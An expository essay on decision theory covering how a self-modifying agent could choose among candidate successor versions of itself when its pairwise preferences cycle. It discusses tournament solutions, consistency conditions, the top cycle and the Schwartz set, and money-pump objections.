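# Choosing among possible successors when preferences are cyclic

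## Why a cycle of preferences leaves no best successor

In decision theory, an agent has cyclic preferences when it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Standard theories of rational choice rule such preferences out because they assume that an agent can rank its options and take the top one. A cycle has no top option, because for every option there is another that the agent prefers. Mathematicians, economists and political scientists have developed procedures for choosing under cyclic preferences, called tournament solutions. Most of this work came from studying elections and sporting contests, where it is common for A to defeat B, B to defeat C, and C to defeat A. A single agent can also use these procedures, including when it may have to choose between different versions of itself.

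Suppose an agent can alter its own memory, temperament or aims, and has narrowed its options to three *successors*, the versions of itself it could become. One of the three may be the agent unchanged. Comparing them two at a time, the agent prefers successor A to B, B to C, and C to A. In symbols, A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A, where X ≻ Y (read "X beats Y") means that the agent prefers X to Y when those are the only two options.

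*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022), a short book on whether rational preferences can be cyclic, states the usual rule for choosing, the Maximization Rule: an agent may choose an option if and only if it prefers no other available option to that one. Here the rule forbids all three options, because the agent prefers C to A, A to B, and B to C. The agent must still end up as one of them, since doing nothing was already one of the options.

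Rubinstein and Segal (2012), in *On the likelihood of cyclic comparisons*, describe a chooser with cyclic preferences as "frozen", and suggest that the experience may lead it to change its preferences until the cycle is gone. This helps less than it seems to when an agent is choosing a successor. Reversing any one of the three preferences breaks the cycle, but each reversal puts a different candidate on top: B if the agent reverses A ≻ B, C if it reverses B ≻ C, and A if it reverses C ≻ A. Deciding which preference to reverse is therefore the same problem as choosing the successor. An agent with revised preferences is also a modified version of the original agent, so it belongs on the list of candidates.

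The failure really does come from the circle. Take any finite set of options and start from any one of them. If something beats it, move to that; if something beats that, move again. Without cycles the walk can never return to an option it has left, so it must stop somewhere, and it can only stop at an option that nothing beats. With A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A it goes round forever. (A cycle further down the field does no harm. Add a fourth successor that beats A, B and C, and the agent can take that one and ignore the circle beneath it. Voting theorists call an option that beats all the others a Condorcet winner.)

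### Menus, tournaments and choice rules

A *menu* is the finite set of successors from which the agent chooses at one time. A menu is a *tournament* when, for every pair of successors on it, exactly one beats the other, which rules out ties and incomparable pairs. A *choice rule* assigns to every menu a non-empty set of acceptable options, called the *choice set*, and rejects the rest. If the choice set has several members, the rule permits any of them.

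This definition requires the accepted set to be non-empty, but "choose what nothing beats" accepts nothing from {A, B, C}, so it isn't a choice rule.

*Tournament Solutions*, a survey by Brandt, Brill and Harrenstein, adds the condition that a rule may depend only on which options beat which, and not on the options' names. Renaming A as B, B as C and C as A leaves the three-way cycle unchanged, so a rule that accepts any one of the three must accept the other two. The survey concludes that every tournament solution keeps all three. These rules can give different answers only on larger menus.

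Choosing from a menu also differs from making a series of swaps. In a menu choice, the agent considers A, B and C together and chooses once. In a series of swaps, it holds one successor as its current plan, accepts or declines one alternative, and then considers the next. Each swap is a choice from a menu of two, so the rule "choose what nothing beats" works for every individual swap, and the problem appears only over the sequence.

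The agent could settle a menu choice through a series of swaps, comparing two successors, dropping the loser for good, and bringing in the next one. This always finishes, but as Bar-Hillel and Margalit point out in *How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive Choice?* (1988), the order of the comparisons can determine the result. If the agent starts with A and C, C survives but then loses to B. If it starts with B and C, A wins in the end, and if it starts with A and B, C does.

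It gets worse with a fourth successor. Let A− be a *soured* copy of A, meaning a copy that is worse in one respect the agent cares about and otherwise the same. The agent prefers A to A−, but suppose the souring is slight enough that A− still beats B. Now compare A with C, the survivor with B, and the survivor of that with A−. C knocks out A, B knocks out C, and A− knocks out B. The agent becomes a spoiled version of something it could have had outright. (Someone who sold the agent these swaps one at a time could profit from exactly this order.)

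### Where cycles come from

This problem matters because fairly sensible agents, not just muddled ones, can come to have cyclic preferences in at least two ways.

Cyclic preferences can arise from differences too small to notice. Gustafsson gives the example of coffee with one, two or three lumps of sugar (A, B and C). The drinker can't taste the difference between one lump and two, or between two and three, and prefers less sugar when the taste is the same, so they prefer A to B and B to C. But they can taste the difference between one lump and three, and they have a sweet tooth, so they prefer C to A. An agent modifying itself can form the same cycle when choosing how much memory to add, if each small increment has a small downside. It can't detect the effect of a single increment, so it prefers to go without, but it finds two increments together worth having.

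Deliberate rounding has the same effect. Bar-Hillel and Margalit take an example from the psychologist Amos Tversky, in which an employer cares most about intelligence but knows that IQ tests are unreliable, and so ignores small gaps in score and goes by experience instead. One applicant has a score of 115 and seven years' experience, another 117 and three years, another 120 and none. The employer prefers the 115 to the 117 and the 117 to the 120, both times on experience, and then the 120 to the 115 on intelligence. (They state the rule as ignoring gaps of less than three points, but the example only works if it ignores a gap of exactly three as well.)

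Tversky found such cycles in actual choices. Nurmi's *Making sense of intransitivity, incompleteness and discontinuity of preferences* describes the five gambles Tversky used, which ran from a 7 in 24 chance of $5.00 to an 11 in 24 chance of $4.00, each with a slightly smaller prize and a slightly better chance than the one before. A sizeable subgroup chose the larger prize when comparing neighbouring gambles, but the better chance when comparing the first with the last. This doesn't show how common cycles are because, according to Bar-Hillel and Margalit, Tversky selected subjects who already seemed to lean towards choosing this way.

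The other source of cycles is a majority among several criteria. In the best-known version, which the Marquis de Condorcet noticed in the eighteenth century, a majority of voters can prefer A to B, a majority B to C and a majority C to A, even though no individual voter's ranking contains a cycle. One person weighing several criteria can form a cycle in the same way. May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, argued that we should expect circular preferences when preferences rest on numerous criteria. He found some evidence by asking 62 college students to compare three hypothetical marriage partners, ranked A, B, C on intelligence, B, C, A on looks and C, A, B on wealth. A therefore beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each on two of the three criteria. Seventeen students had cyclic preferences, all in the direction expected if they followed the majority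 of criteria.

The other 45 students ranked the candidates, 21 of them by intelligence alone. So people don't always use the majority method, and an agent that can say how much wealth a given amount of intelligence is worth doesn't need it. But an agent that can't make such trade-offs may find the method hard to avoid, and requiring a bigger majority doesn't always prevent cycles. Bar-Hillel and Margalit imagine a chooser who prefers one option to another only if it is better on at least eleven of twelve criteria. With twelve options, the chooser's preferences can still form a cycle.

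Some apparent cycles are just noise. Rubinstein and Segal study a chooser who compares two uncertain options by sampling each once and preferring the one that gave the higher value, with fresh samples for every comparison. With three options, the probability of a cycle is at most 8/27. An agent that compared two candidate successors by testing each once would be doing much the same thing, and if it found a cycle, it could sensibly run more tests. The discussion below concerns cycles that remain after further testing.

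Scholars disagree about whether an agent ought to have cyclic preferences. Gustafsson argues that they are irrational, while Bar-Hillel and Margalit hold that other considerations sometimes outweigh the strong demand for a consistent ranking. Nurmi, in *Institution Design and the Preference Ranking Assumption*, goes further and recommends tournaments as a starting point for modelling one person's opinions, arguing that the reason for preferring A to B may have nothing to do with the reason for preferring B to C. Whoever is right, an agent that already has cyclic preferences needs some way of choosing.

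### Any pattern can occur

The three-way cycle is the simplest case, but sensible criteria can produce any pattern of preferences. McGarvey (1953), in *A Theorem on the Construction of Voting Paradoxes*, proved this for simple majority decision among individuals with consistent rankings. Kalai (2004), in *Social Indeterminacy*, gives the modern statement that for every asymmetric relation on a finite set of candidates (a relation in which X and Y never both beat each other), there are voters with strict rankings whose majorities reproduce it exactly. Every tournament is a relation of this kind. The theorem also applies to a single agent if each voter is replaced by a criterion that ranks the candidates.

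Brandt and colleagues present a proof by construction. For each pair in which X should beat Y, the construction adds two criteria. The first ranks X first, Y second, and the rest in some order. The second ranks the rest first, in the reverse order, followed by X and then Y. Both criteria rank X above Y, but they disagree about every other pair, so they cancel out on those pairs. Once this is done for every pair, the majorities give the required pattern. A tournament with *m* options has *m*(*m* − 1)/2 pairs, so the construction uses *m*(*m* − 1) criteria, or 20 for five options.

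That number is usually far larger than necessary. Later work by Stearns and by Erdős and Moser reduced it to the order of *m*/log *m*. The theorem doesn't show which patterns are likely, and an agent with a few sensible criteria may not often meet the stranger ones. But the agent can't rule out any tournament in advance, so its choice rule has to handle all of them.

### Two menus

Two small menus show most of the differences between the rules. Menu 1 consists of the options in the cycle and the soured copy of A.

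| Successor | Beats | Loses to |
|---|---|---|
| A | A−, B | C |
| A− | B | A, C |
| B | C | A, A− |
| C | A, A− | B |

This example is Gustafsson's. He supports A− ≻ B by arguing that anyone who prefers A to B must do so by some margin, so they will still prefer A− to B if A− is worse than A by a small enough amount. The preference for C over A− is an extra assumption, but a plausible one, since an agent that prefers C to A will presumably also prefer C to a worse version of A. Gustafsson's options are things like cups of coffee, and the agents in *Money-Pump Arguments* keep the same preferences throughout a decision problem. Treating the options as successors therefore goes beyond his use of the example and needs its own defence.

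Menu 2 has five successors and no soured copies.

| Successor | Beats | Loses to |
|---|---|---|
| A | B, D | C, E |
| B | C, E | A, D |
| C | A, D, E | B |
| D | B, E | A, C |
| E | A | B, C, D |

Three criteria are enough to generate the table. Suppose the first ranks the successors C, A, D, B, E, the second B, C, E, A, D, and the third D, E, A, B, C. The table then follows from taking the majority ranking for each of the ten pairs. Every successor on either menu loses to at least one other on that menu, so the rule "choose what nothing beats" accepts no successor from Menu 1 or Menu 2.

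Removing E from Menu 2 leaves the same structure as Menu 1, with D in the place of A−. A and C beat D, and D beats only B. A rule that ignores names must therefore treat D in this reduced menu as it treats A− in Menu 1, even if D is not a copy of A. E is a weak candidate that beats only A, but the agent's verdict on D may still depend on whether E is available.

So the agent needs to ask of any rule whether it could apply the rule consistently as successors become available or unavailable, and how many successors the rule would leave to choose from.

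## What it can mean to choose consistently when preferences cycle

The best-known test of consistency between menus is condition α, which comes from the economist Amartya Sen. If an agent accepts an option from a menu, it must also accept that option from any smaller menu that still contains it. Writing S(M) for the choice set from a menu M, the condition is:

if x ∈ S(M) and x ∈ N ⊆ M, then x ∈ S(N).

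This seems hard to object to, because an agent that would be content to become A when A, B and C are all possible has no obvious reason to refuse A after learning that B is impossible.

When preferences are cyclic, no rule can satisfy α if it follows the agent's preferences on menus of two, meaning that it accepts only X from {X, Y} whenever X beats Y. Suppose the cycle is A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A. The rule has to accept something from {A, B, C}. If it accepts A, it violates α, because C beats A and so the rule rejects A from the smaller menu {A, C}. If it accepts B, the same problem arises with {A, B}, and if it accepts C, with {B, C}. The proof works on any menu where every option loses to some other, because for any option x that the rule accepts, there is a y that beats it, and the rule rejects x from {x, y}.

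An agent with cyclic preferences has to give up either α or some of its pairwise preferences. It can satisfy α by accepting every successor on every menu or by ranking successors alphabetically, but the alphabetical rule picks A over C when the agent prefers C.

A's status changes for a reason we can at least understand. When all three successors are available, C beats A, but B beats C. If B is removed, no remaining successor beats C.

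### Weaker tests

Sen's condition γ runs from smaller menus to larger ones. An option that the agent accepts from each of two menus must be acceptable when the menus are combined:

if x ∈ S(M) and x ∈ S(N), then x ∈ S(M ∪ N).

Menu 1 consists of the three-way cycle A, B, C and A−, the soured copy of A. A rule that ignores names accepts A from {A, B, C}, and a rule that follows pairwise preference accepts A from {A, A−}. A rule that does both and satisfies γ must therefore accept A from all four. The same argument doesn't work for A−, because the rule accepts it from {A−, B, C}, which is also a cycle, but rejects it from {A, A−}.

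γ also guarantees a place for any successor that beats all the others, because that successor wins every menu of two it appears on, and together those menus make up the whole menu. But γ never gives a reason to reject anything. A rule that takes the winner from every pair and accepts everything from larger menus passes.

Brandt, Seedig and colleagues (2020), in *On the Structure of Stable Tournament Solutions*, use versions of α and γ that apply to whole choice sets instead of single options:

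α̂: if S(M) ⊆ N ⊆ M, then S(N) = S(M).

γ̂: if S(M) = S(N), then S(M ∪ N) = S(M).

Under α̂, removing rejected options doesn't change which options the agent accepts. Under γ̂, if the agent would accept exactly the same successors from two menus, it also accepts exactly those successors from the combined menu. The proof against α doesn't carry over to α̂, because a rule that accepts all of A, B and C rejects none of them, so α̂ doesn't restrict what the rule accepts when one of them is removed.

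α̂ still has some force in a three-way cycle. Suppose a rule accepts only A. Then B is a rejected option, so removing it should change nothing, and the rule must accept A from {A, C}, where C beats it. Suppose instead that the rule accepts A and B. Removing C should change nothing, so the rule must accept both from {A, B}, although A beats B. Every other way of accepting just one or two fails for the same reason. So a rule that satisfies α̂ and follows pairwise preference has to keep all three, even if it is free to take account of the options' names. An agent that wants to settle a three-way cycle by tossing a coin has to toss it after applying the rule.

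α̂ also implies that applying the rule to its own shortlist never shortens the list. If the agent uses the rule to narrow ten successors to four, applying it again to those four returns all four.

Together, α̂ and γ̂ are equivalent to *stability*. Loosely, a stable rule gives the same choice set when rejected options come or go. For the exact definition, take a menu M and a group X of successors on it, and check two things:

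- The rule accepts every member of X when X is the whole menu, so S(X) = X.
- The rule rejects any outsider added to X alone, so a ∉ S(X ∪ {a}) for every a in M but not in X.

A rule is stable if every menu contains exactly one group that passes both checks and has no smaller such group inside it, and the rule always chooses that group. Brandt and Harrenstein proved in 2011 that a rule is stable if and only if it satisfies α̂ and γ̂. Together, α̂ and γ̂ are equivalent to the condition that, for any menus M and N that both contain X, S(M ∪ N) = X if and only if S(M) = S(N) = X.

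Brandt and colleagues give a small example of an unstable rule in which the preferences don't cycle. An agent ranks P above Q above R. It chooses the better option from any pair, but accepts all three from {P, Q, R}. The group {P} passes both checks, since the agent rejects Q or R when either is added to it, so a stable rule would have led the agent to accept only P. The rule violates γ̂ because the agent accepts only P from {P, Q} and only P from {P, R}, but also accepts Q and R when the two menus are combined.

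Stability restores some of what the agent lost by giving up α. No ranking of single successors can account for its choices, but Brandt and Harrenstein showed that a preference relation on *sets* of successors can if the rule is stable. Brandt and colleagues add that all of a stable rule's choices can be worked out from the cases where it rejects exactly one option from a menu.

But stability can be very hard to check. For more than two decades, nobody knew whether a rule called the tournament equilibrium set was stable. The first disproof showed that counterexamples exist with about 10^136 options, and Brandt and colleagues later found one with 24.

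### Near-copies and soured copies

None of these conditions deals directly with near-copies, and a self-modifying agent may have plenty of them, since it can usually produce another version of a candidate with some small setting changed. The relevant test is *composition-consistency*. Count a group of successors as near-copies if every successor outside the group either beats all of them or loses to all of them. Divide the menu into such groups, some of which may have only one member, and treat each group as a single option. A rule is composition-consistent if it gives the same result whether the agent applies it to the whole menu at once, or first to the groups and then within each group it accepts:

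S(M) = the union of S(K) over all accepted groups K.

So adding further variants of A has no effect on whether the agent accepts B or C. (Voting theorists worry about the same thing when a party fields several nearly identical candidates.)

In Menu 1, A and A− both beat B and lose to C, so they are near-copies. The group {A, A−} forms a three-way cycle with B and C, and a rule that doesn't depend on names selects all three. Within the group, A beats A−, so only A is chosen from it, and the full choice set is {A, B, C}.

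A last test is that the agent should never choose a soured option A−, a worse version of A, when A itself is on the menu. Composition-consistency guarantees this only when A and A− compare the same way with every other option. If A beats B but A− loses to B, then A and A− aren't near-copies, and the test has to be added as a separate requirement.

Unlike the others, this test concerns what the options are like, whereas a tournament rule depends only on which options beat which. To guarantee that it rejects A− on Menu 1, such a rule has to reject *anything* in the same position. Menu 2 without E has the same structure as Menu 1, with D in A−'s place, so the rule must reject D there. If the rule rejects E from the full Menu 2, α̂ requires it to choose as it would without E, so it must again reject D. An agent using a tournament rule therefore can't accept D and reject E on Menu 2 while satisfying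 α̂ and refusing soured options.

Widening the test to reject every option that does worse than another in all circumstances could rule out every option. Baumann (2022), in *Rational Intransitive Preferences*, has an example that shows the problem. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and three states of the world are equally likely. One gamble gives A, B and C in the three states, and another gives B, C and A. The agent prefers the outcome of the first gamble in every state, although both gambles give the same outcomes with the same probabilities. A third gamble gives C, A and B. It does worse than the second gamble in every state and better than the first in every state. Each of the three does worse than another in every state, so the wider test would reject them all. Souring can't produce this circle as long as the agent's preferences within the one soured respect don't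 cycle.

### The objection that something better was on offer

Someone could accept all of this and still object that it misses the problem, which is that whatever the agent chooses from a cycle, it preferred another available option.

The economist Gordon Tullock, whom Baumann quotes, made an early version of this objection in 1964. He argues that a person who supposedly prefers A to B, B to C and C to A must still name one option, say A, when asked which of the three they prefer. That answer "contradicts the statement that he prefers C to A", so Tullock concludes that the person never had cyclic preferences.

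The weak step in Tullock's argument is the inference that someone who chooses A from the three options would also prefer A in a choice between A and C, which is just condition α. Anyone who has cyclic preferences and follows them in pairwise choices must violate α, so Tullock's argument assumes that no one chooses this way.

Bar-Hillel and Margalit reach a conclusion close to Tullock's by a different argument. They suggest that perhaps only choices form cycles, never preferences. In the hiring example, the employer who ignores small gaps in IQ scores may have a consistent underlying ranking that the rounding hides. Using raw scores would have produced a ranking and changed the verdict only between applicants who were close. Bar-Hillel and Margalit admit that the general claim would be difficult to substantiate, because they have no way to learn what someone prefers except from what that person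 chooses.

Gustafsson's version, from 2013, is more careful. It allows that people have cyclic preferences and argues that such preferences are irrational. It uses the example of Mr. S, whom Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes introduced in 1955. He can be a full professor on $5,000, an associate professor on $5,500 or an assistant professor on $6,000. He prefers full to associate and associate to assistant, but assistant to full. Philosophers usually imagine someone exploiting Mr. S through a series of trades, and others reply that he could see what was happening and refuse. Gustafsson instead has Mr. S choose from all three jobs at once. Whichever job he takes, he prefers another that he could have had, and he can't avoid this through foresight.

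To conclude from the choice that the preferences are irrational, this argument needs the further premise that a combination of preferences is irrational in every situation if it would force someone to violate a requirement of rationality in even one possible situation. Gustafsson states this premise in the later *Money-Pump Arguments*. The argument also needs the Maximization Rule to be a requirement of rationality. The main replies dispute that rule or its application to three options.

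Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, replies that Gustafsson assumes that preferences between pairs determine preferences among three options. Forcing Mr. S to choose ensures that he will take some job, but it doesn't show that he would rather have a different one when he considers all three. Levy notes that Gustafsson needs only α to link the two kinds of preference, but sees no reason to accept α.

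Levy's main example comes from the philosopher John Broome. Maurice prefers home to Rome, and he prefers Rome to mountaineering because Rome would be cultured. But he prefers mountaineering to home, because staying home when he could be climbing would be cowardly. If he is offered all three, he can happily go to Rome, since no one would call that cowardly.

Gustafsson answers this sort of case by describing the options more finely. Staying home as a coward and staying home without being a coward are different outcomes, and once we separate them, Maurice's preferences no longer form a cycle. Levy accepts that this may work for Maurice, but argues that it can't explain away every cycle, because otherwise a ban on cycles would forbid nothing. In a cycle that it can't explain away, the agent has to treat choosing C over A and choosing C over B as equivalent. But it may still regard choosing C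 over both A and B differently, so it could choose A from the three without regret.

That is possible, but Levy doesn't say why the agent would regard C differently in the larger menu. Gustafsson's argument does have a gap, but it's less clear how often an agent could use it.

Bar-Hillel and Margalit give an example where the reason is plain, taken from the statistician Colin Blyth. Three runners race. A always takes 4 minutes. B takes 1 minute with probability 0.22, 3 minutes with probability 0.22 and 5 minutes with probability 0.56. C takes 2 minutes with probability 0.49 and 6 minutes with probability 0.51. In two-runner races, A is more likely than not to beat B (0.56) and to beat C (0.51), and B is more likely than not to beat C (about 0.62). But when all three run, C is the most likely winner (about 0.38, against 0.33 for B and 0.29 for A). Someone betting on the winner should therefore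 back A against either rival alone, but C when all three run. So even without a cycle, the best choice from each pair doesn't determine the best choice from all three.

This works because the value of a bet depends on who else is running. Bar-Hillel and Margalit doubt that many choices are like that. Someone eating a pie mostly cares how it tastes, and would rather have a delicious pie that isn't the best on the tray than a horrible one that is. The example of the runners doesn't support Levy's view in cases where an option is worth the same whatever the agent turned down.

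Piper (2014), in *The Money Pump Is Necessarily Diachronic*, denies that a single choice can involve a cycle. If Mr. S chooses once from three jobs, he most prefers whichever he takes, and any cycle must come from his earlier choices. This argument assumes, as Piper says, that preferences are whatever choices reveal. Without that assumption the argument fails, because an agent can know which of two successors it would take without ever having faced the choice.

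Baumann answers Tullock in a way that conflicts with Levy. On Baumann's view, people compare options two at a time and have no preferences among three apart from those comparisons. Taking A from a menu of three therefore doesn't express a preference for A over C, so it doesn't contradict a preference for C over A. But if Baumann is right, Levy's reply fails, because the agent has no separate three-way preference to satisfy. Either reply, if correct, would be enough to answer Tullock.

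Baumann then has to accept that the agent ends up with something it likes less than an available alternative, and argues that this is no fault. Fred can have pizza for $2, spaghetti for $4 or saltimbocca for $6. A $2 difference hardly matters to him and a $4 difference matters a lot. Baumann puts illustrative numbers on this, adding the gain in taste to the gain or loss in money:

| Comparison | Taste | Money | Total |
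|---|---|---|---|
| Spaghetti over pizza | +0.3 | −0.001 | +0.299 |
| Saltimbocca over spaghetti | +0.3 | −0.001 | +0.299 |
| Pizza over saltimbocca | −0.6 | +0.799 | +0.199 |

Every total is positive, so Fred's preferences form a cycle. Whichever lunch he chooses, there is another he prefers. Baumann argues that if Fred can't do better, it isn't true that he ought to.

This is a good defence of Fred's choice, but Gustafsson objects to Fred's preferences. Baumann replies that these preferences follow from having two criteria, one of which doesn't add up evenly, and that nobody has given an independent reason to call this irrational. Readers who find α obvious will think that α is such a reason.

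Baumann's practical advice to Fred is to just pick something. Bar-Hillel and Margalit point out that people often find arbitrary picking morally or politically unacceptable, and that a rule based on comparisons at least gives grounds for the choice. Simply picking is also a problem on Menu 1, where every successor, including A−, loses to another. If that is all that matters, the agent may as well pick A−.

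### Giving up the maximum

Thomas Schwartz's *Social Rationality* (2018) describes the usual contrast between a rational individual, who always makes a most preferred choice, and a society with cyclic preferences, which can't. Schwartz had been proposing a different standard of rational choice since the early 1970s, including in the article "Rationality and the Myth of the Maximum". Tungodden and Vallentyne's *Paretian Egalitarianism and Transitivity*, a draft paper on how to choose when values conflict, explains this standard. The agent looks for as small a group of options as possible that no option outside the group beats, rather than for a single option that nothing beats.

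The new standard can reasonably be considered an extension of the old one. When there are no cycles, the smallest such groups are the single options that nothing beats, so the two standards agree. They differ only when there is no unbeaten option, and in that case the old standard is no help in choosing.

Gustafsson could accept this as advice and still hold that the preferences are irrational. *Money-Pump Arguments* gives agents with cyclic preferences a rule that accepts some options from a cycle, and bases its case against those preferences on what happens over a series of trades. Schwartz's proposal shows that such an agent can choose in a principled way, but it doesn't settle whether the agent should have those preferences.

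Tungodden and Vallentyne also want to give up the maximum, but they reject Schwartz's replacement. They propose that the agent may not accept an option if it also accepts a better one that nothing beats, and may not reject an option unless it accepts a better one that nothing beats. They prove that the only rule satisfying both conditions is to reject exactly those options that lose to some unbeaten option. Their counterexamples to Schwartz use pairs that the agent can't compare, so they don't arise in tournaments, where every pair has a winner.

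Their condition on rejecting options is too strict for tournaments, because it lets an agent use only unbeaten options to reject others. Every option on Menu 1 loses to another, so the agent has to accept all four successors, including A−. An agent that no longer requires acceptable options to be unbeaten must also drop that requirement for the options it uses to reject others. Losing to A has to count against A−, even though A loses to C.

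## The top cycle and the Schwartz set

Even when every option loses to some other, an agent may be able to rule some out. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats A, all three beat P and Q, and P beats Q. No option is best, but the agent has no reason to take P or Q. The *top cycle* rule accepts the smallest non-empty set whose members all beat everything outside it, which here is {A, B, C}.

Several authors invented the rule independently, and *On Locally Rationalizable Social Choice Functions* (2022) lists four names for it. The statistician I. J. Good described it in 1971 and J. H. Smith in 1973, so voting theorists often call it the Good set or the Smith set. Schwartz proposed a similar rule, the *Schwartz set*, in 1970. The two rules agree on every tournament and can differ only when some pairs have no winner.

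### Finding the top cycle

The definition assumes that there is only one smallest set, which Brandt, Fischer and Harrenstein prove in *The Computational Complexity of Choice Sets*. If each of two sets beats everything outside it and neither contains the other, then some x is only in the first and some y is only in the second, so x beats y and y beats x, which is impossible. Sets of this kind are therefore nested, with the whole menu as the largest and the top cycle as the smallest.

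In a tournament, an option belongs to the top cycle exactly when it can reach every other option through a chain of wins, as X reaches Z if X ≻ Y ≻ Z. To see why every member can do this, let S be the set containing any option A and everything that can reach A. No option outside S beats one inside, because it could then reach A too. So every option in S beats every option outside it, and S must contain the whole top cycle. Conversely, an option outside the top cycle can't reach one inside, because somewhere along the chain an outside option would have to beat a member.

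We can find the top cycle by grouping options that can reach each other through these chains (graph theorists call such a group a strongly connected component). Between any two groups, all the wins go the same way, since wins in both directions would let their members reach each other and make them one group. The groups therefore form a ranking even though the options don't, and the first group is the top cycle. In the example above, the ranking is {A, B, C}, then {P}, then {Q}.

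Standard methods such as Tarjan's algorithm find the groups in time proportional to the size of the preference table, according to the survey by Brandt and colleagues. A thousand successors make 499,500 pairs, which a computer can process quickly. The agent will usually need far more effort to form the preferences than to apply the rule.

An easier method for small menus starts with the options that have the most wins. These always belong to the top cycle, because a member beats every outsider and an outsider beats only other outsiders. The method then adds any option that beats something already in the set, and repeats this step until no more options qualify.

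On Menu 1, A and C have the most wins, with two each, so both are in the top cycle. B beats C and A− beats B, so the top cycle contains all four options. On Menu 2, C has the most wins, with three, so it is in the top cycle. B beats C, A and D beat B, and E beats A, so the top cycle contains all five options.

Each menu has a cycle that contains all its options: A ≻ A− ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A on Menu 1, and A ≻ D ≻ B ≻ C ≻ E ≻ A on Menu 2. Whenever a menu has such a cycle, every option can reach every other, so the top cycle excludes nothing. This is nearly always the outcome on large menus with random preferences.

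Suppose an agent looks at successors one at a time, must take each one or give it up for good, and foresees its own later choices. Early work on voting agendas, which Brandt and colleagues summarise, showed that the top cycle is exactly the set of options that can win under some order. If the order on Menu 1 is A−, B, C, A, the agent takes A− at once. It can see that it would take C over A at the end, and B over C before that, so turning down A− would leave it with B. Because the top cycle includes every option that some order could produce, it doesn't remove the influence of order on the outcome.

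### Ties and uncompared pairs

An agent comparing very different successors may find pairs where neither beats the other, because it is indifferent or because it can't compare them. The top cycle requires its members to beat everything outside it, while the Schwartz set requires only that nothing outside beats a member. Several sets may meet this weaker requirement without containing a smaller set that also meets it, and the Schwartz set includes the members of all of them.

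| Menu | Top cycle | Schwartz set |
|---|---|---|
| A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A; F loses to B and C and ties with A | A, B, C, F | A, B, C |
| A ≻ A−; the agent can't compare G with either | A, A−, G | A, G |
| P ≻ Q ≻ R; P ties with R | P, Q, R | P |

On the menu with F, the top cycle is larger than {A, B, C} because A doesn't beat F. But {A, B, C} meets Schwartz's requirement because F doesn't beat A, B or C. No smaller set within {A, B, C} meets it, since one of the smaller set's members would lose to an option left out. F doesn't belong to any other minimal set that meets the requirement. Any set containing F would also need B and C, which beat F, and A, which beats B, so it would contain {A, B, C} and wouldn't be minimal.

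The definition in terms of chains also differs between the two sets. Brandt, Fischer and Harrenstein show that the top cycle allows ties as links, so F reaches A through their tie, and then B and C through A. The Schwartz set allows only wins as links, but an option needs to reach only the options that can reach it. F is not in the Schwartz set because B can reach F, but F can't reach any option through wins alone.

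Which rule is more sensible depends on why the pair has no winner. Suppose the agent hasn't finished comparing A with F. If it ends up preferring A, F loses to everything and the top cycle is {A, B, C}. If it ends up preferring F, all four options form a cycle and the top cycle keeps them all. As Brandt and colleagues explain, the top cycle with ties accepts an option exactly when it would accept that option under some way of settling the open pairs. An agent that expects to finish its comparisons later has a good reason not to discard F yet.

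If neither option in the pair will ever beat the other, the menu with G counts against the top cycle. The preferences on that menu contain no cycle and A beats A−, yet the top cycle includes A− because G doesn't beat it. The Schwartz set includes only A and G, the two options that nothing beats.

But the Schwartz set isn't stable once ties are possible. On the menu with P, Q and R, it accepts only P, because Q loses to P and R loses to Q. If the agent now learns that Q is impossible, only P and R remain, and since they tie, the rule accepts both. Removing a rejected option has changed the choice set, which violates α̂. The top cycle remains stable with ties, but it accepts all three options on the original menu.

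With a small change, the grouping algorithm can find the Schwartz set. It forms the groups from wins alone, then keeps every group that no outside option beats. According to Brandt, Fischer and Harrenstein, checking whether an option belongs is harder in a technical sense, because the agent may have to follow long chains of wins. The agent can avoid this when ties also count as links, because among the options reachable from any given option, at least one reaches all the others in at most two steps.

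### Stability and soured options

On tournaments the two rules coincide, so they satisfy and violate the same conditions. Both are stable, meaning that they satisfy α̂ and γ̂. For α̂, suppose T is the top cycle of a menu and the agent removes some rejected options. T still beats everything that remains outside it. No smaller part of T can do the same, because that part would also have beaten the removed options, and T would not have been the smallest such set in the original menu. For γ̂, suppose T is the top cycle of two menus. T beats everything else on both, so it is the top cycle of the combined menu.

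The top cycle also satisfies γ. An option accepted from each of two menus can reach every option on both through chains of wins, and those chains still exist when the agent combines the menus.

Despite this good record, the top cycle accepts the soured copy A− on Menu 1 even though A is also available. It does so because A− beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Applying the rule again to its own shortlist doesn't help, since a stable rule returns the same four options.

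The result also violates composition-consistency, since A and A− are near-copies. If the agent applies the top cycle first to the groups and then within them, it keeps {A, B, C}, but if it applies the rule to the whole menu at once, it also keeps A−.

The top cycle does pass a weaker version of the test. Changing the agent's preferences within a group of near-copies never affects which options outside the group the agent accepts, or whether it accepts anything from the group. The rule goes wrong only in which near-copies the agent accepts.

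Menu 1 limits how much worse than A an accepted option can be. If A− were bad enough for B to beat it, A− would beat nothing and the rule would reject it. A larger menu removes this limit. If we add versions of A, B and C soured between one and a hundred times, and the original pattern of preferences holds at every level, then A soured a hundred times beats B soured 99 times, which beats C soured 99 times, which beats A soured 99 times. The chain continues up to A, and A can reach everything else. The top cycle therefore accepts A soured a hundred times from a menu that includes A itself.

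Gustafsson raises this problem against Schwartz's 1970 rule, citing Peter Fishburn's *Condorcet Social Choice Functions* (1977). In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson needs a rule for an agent who has cyclic preferences and compares whole plans before trading. Gustafsson notes that Schwartz's rule would permit A− from Menu 1, and instead uses the uncovered set, which excludes A− because A beats both A− and everything that A− beats.

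A money pump normally takes a series of trades to make someone pay for something they could have kept for free. The top cycle permits the same loss in a single choice. This counts against the rule, but not yet against the preferences, because the uncovered set excludes A− given the same preferences.

A similar fault occurs in elections, the subject of Fishburn's paper. Suppose three voters rank the options A, A−, B, C; B, C, A, A−; and C, A, A−, B. Their majority preferences are the same as the preferences in Menu 1. The top cycle still includes A−, even though all three voters prefer A to A−.

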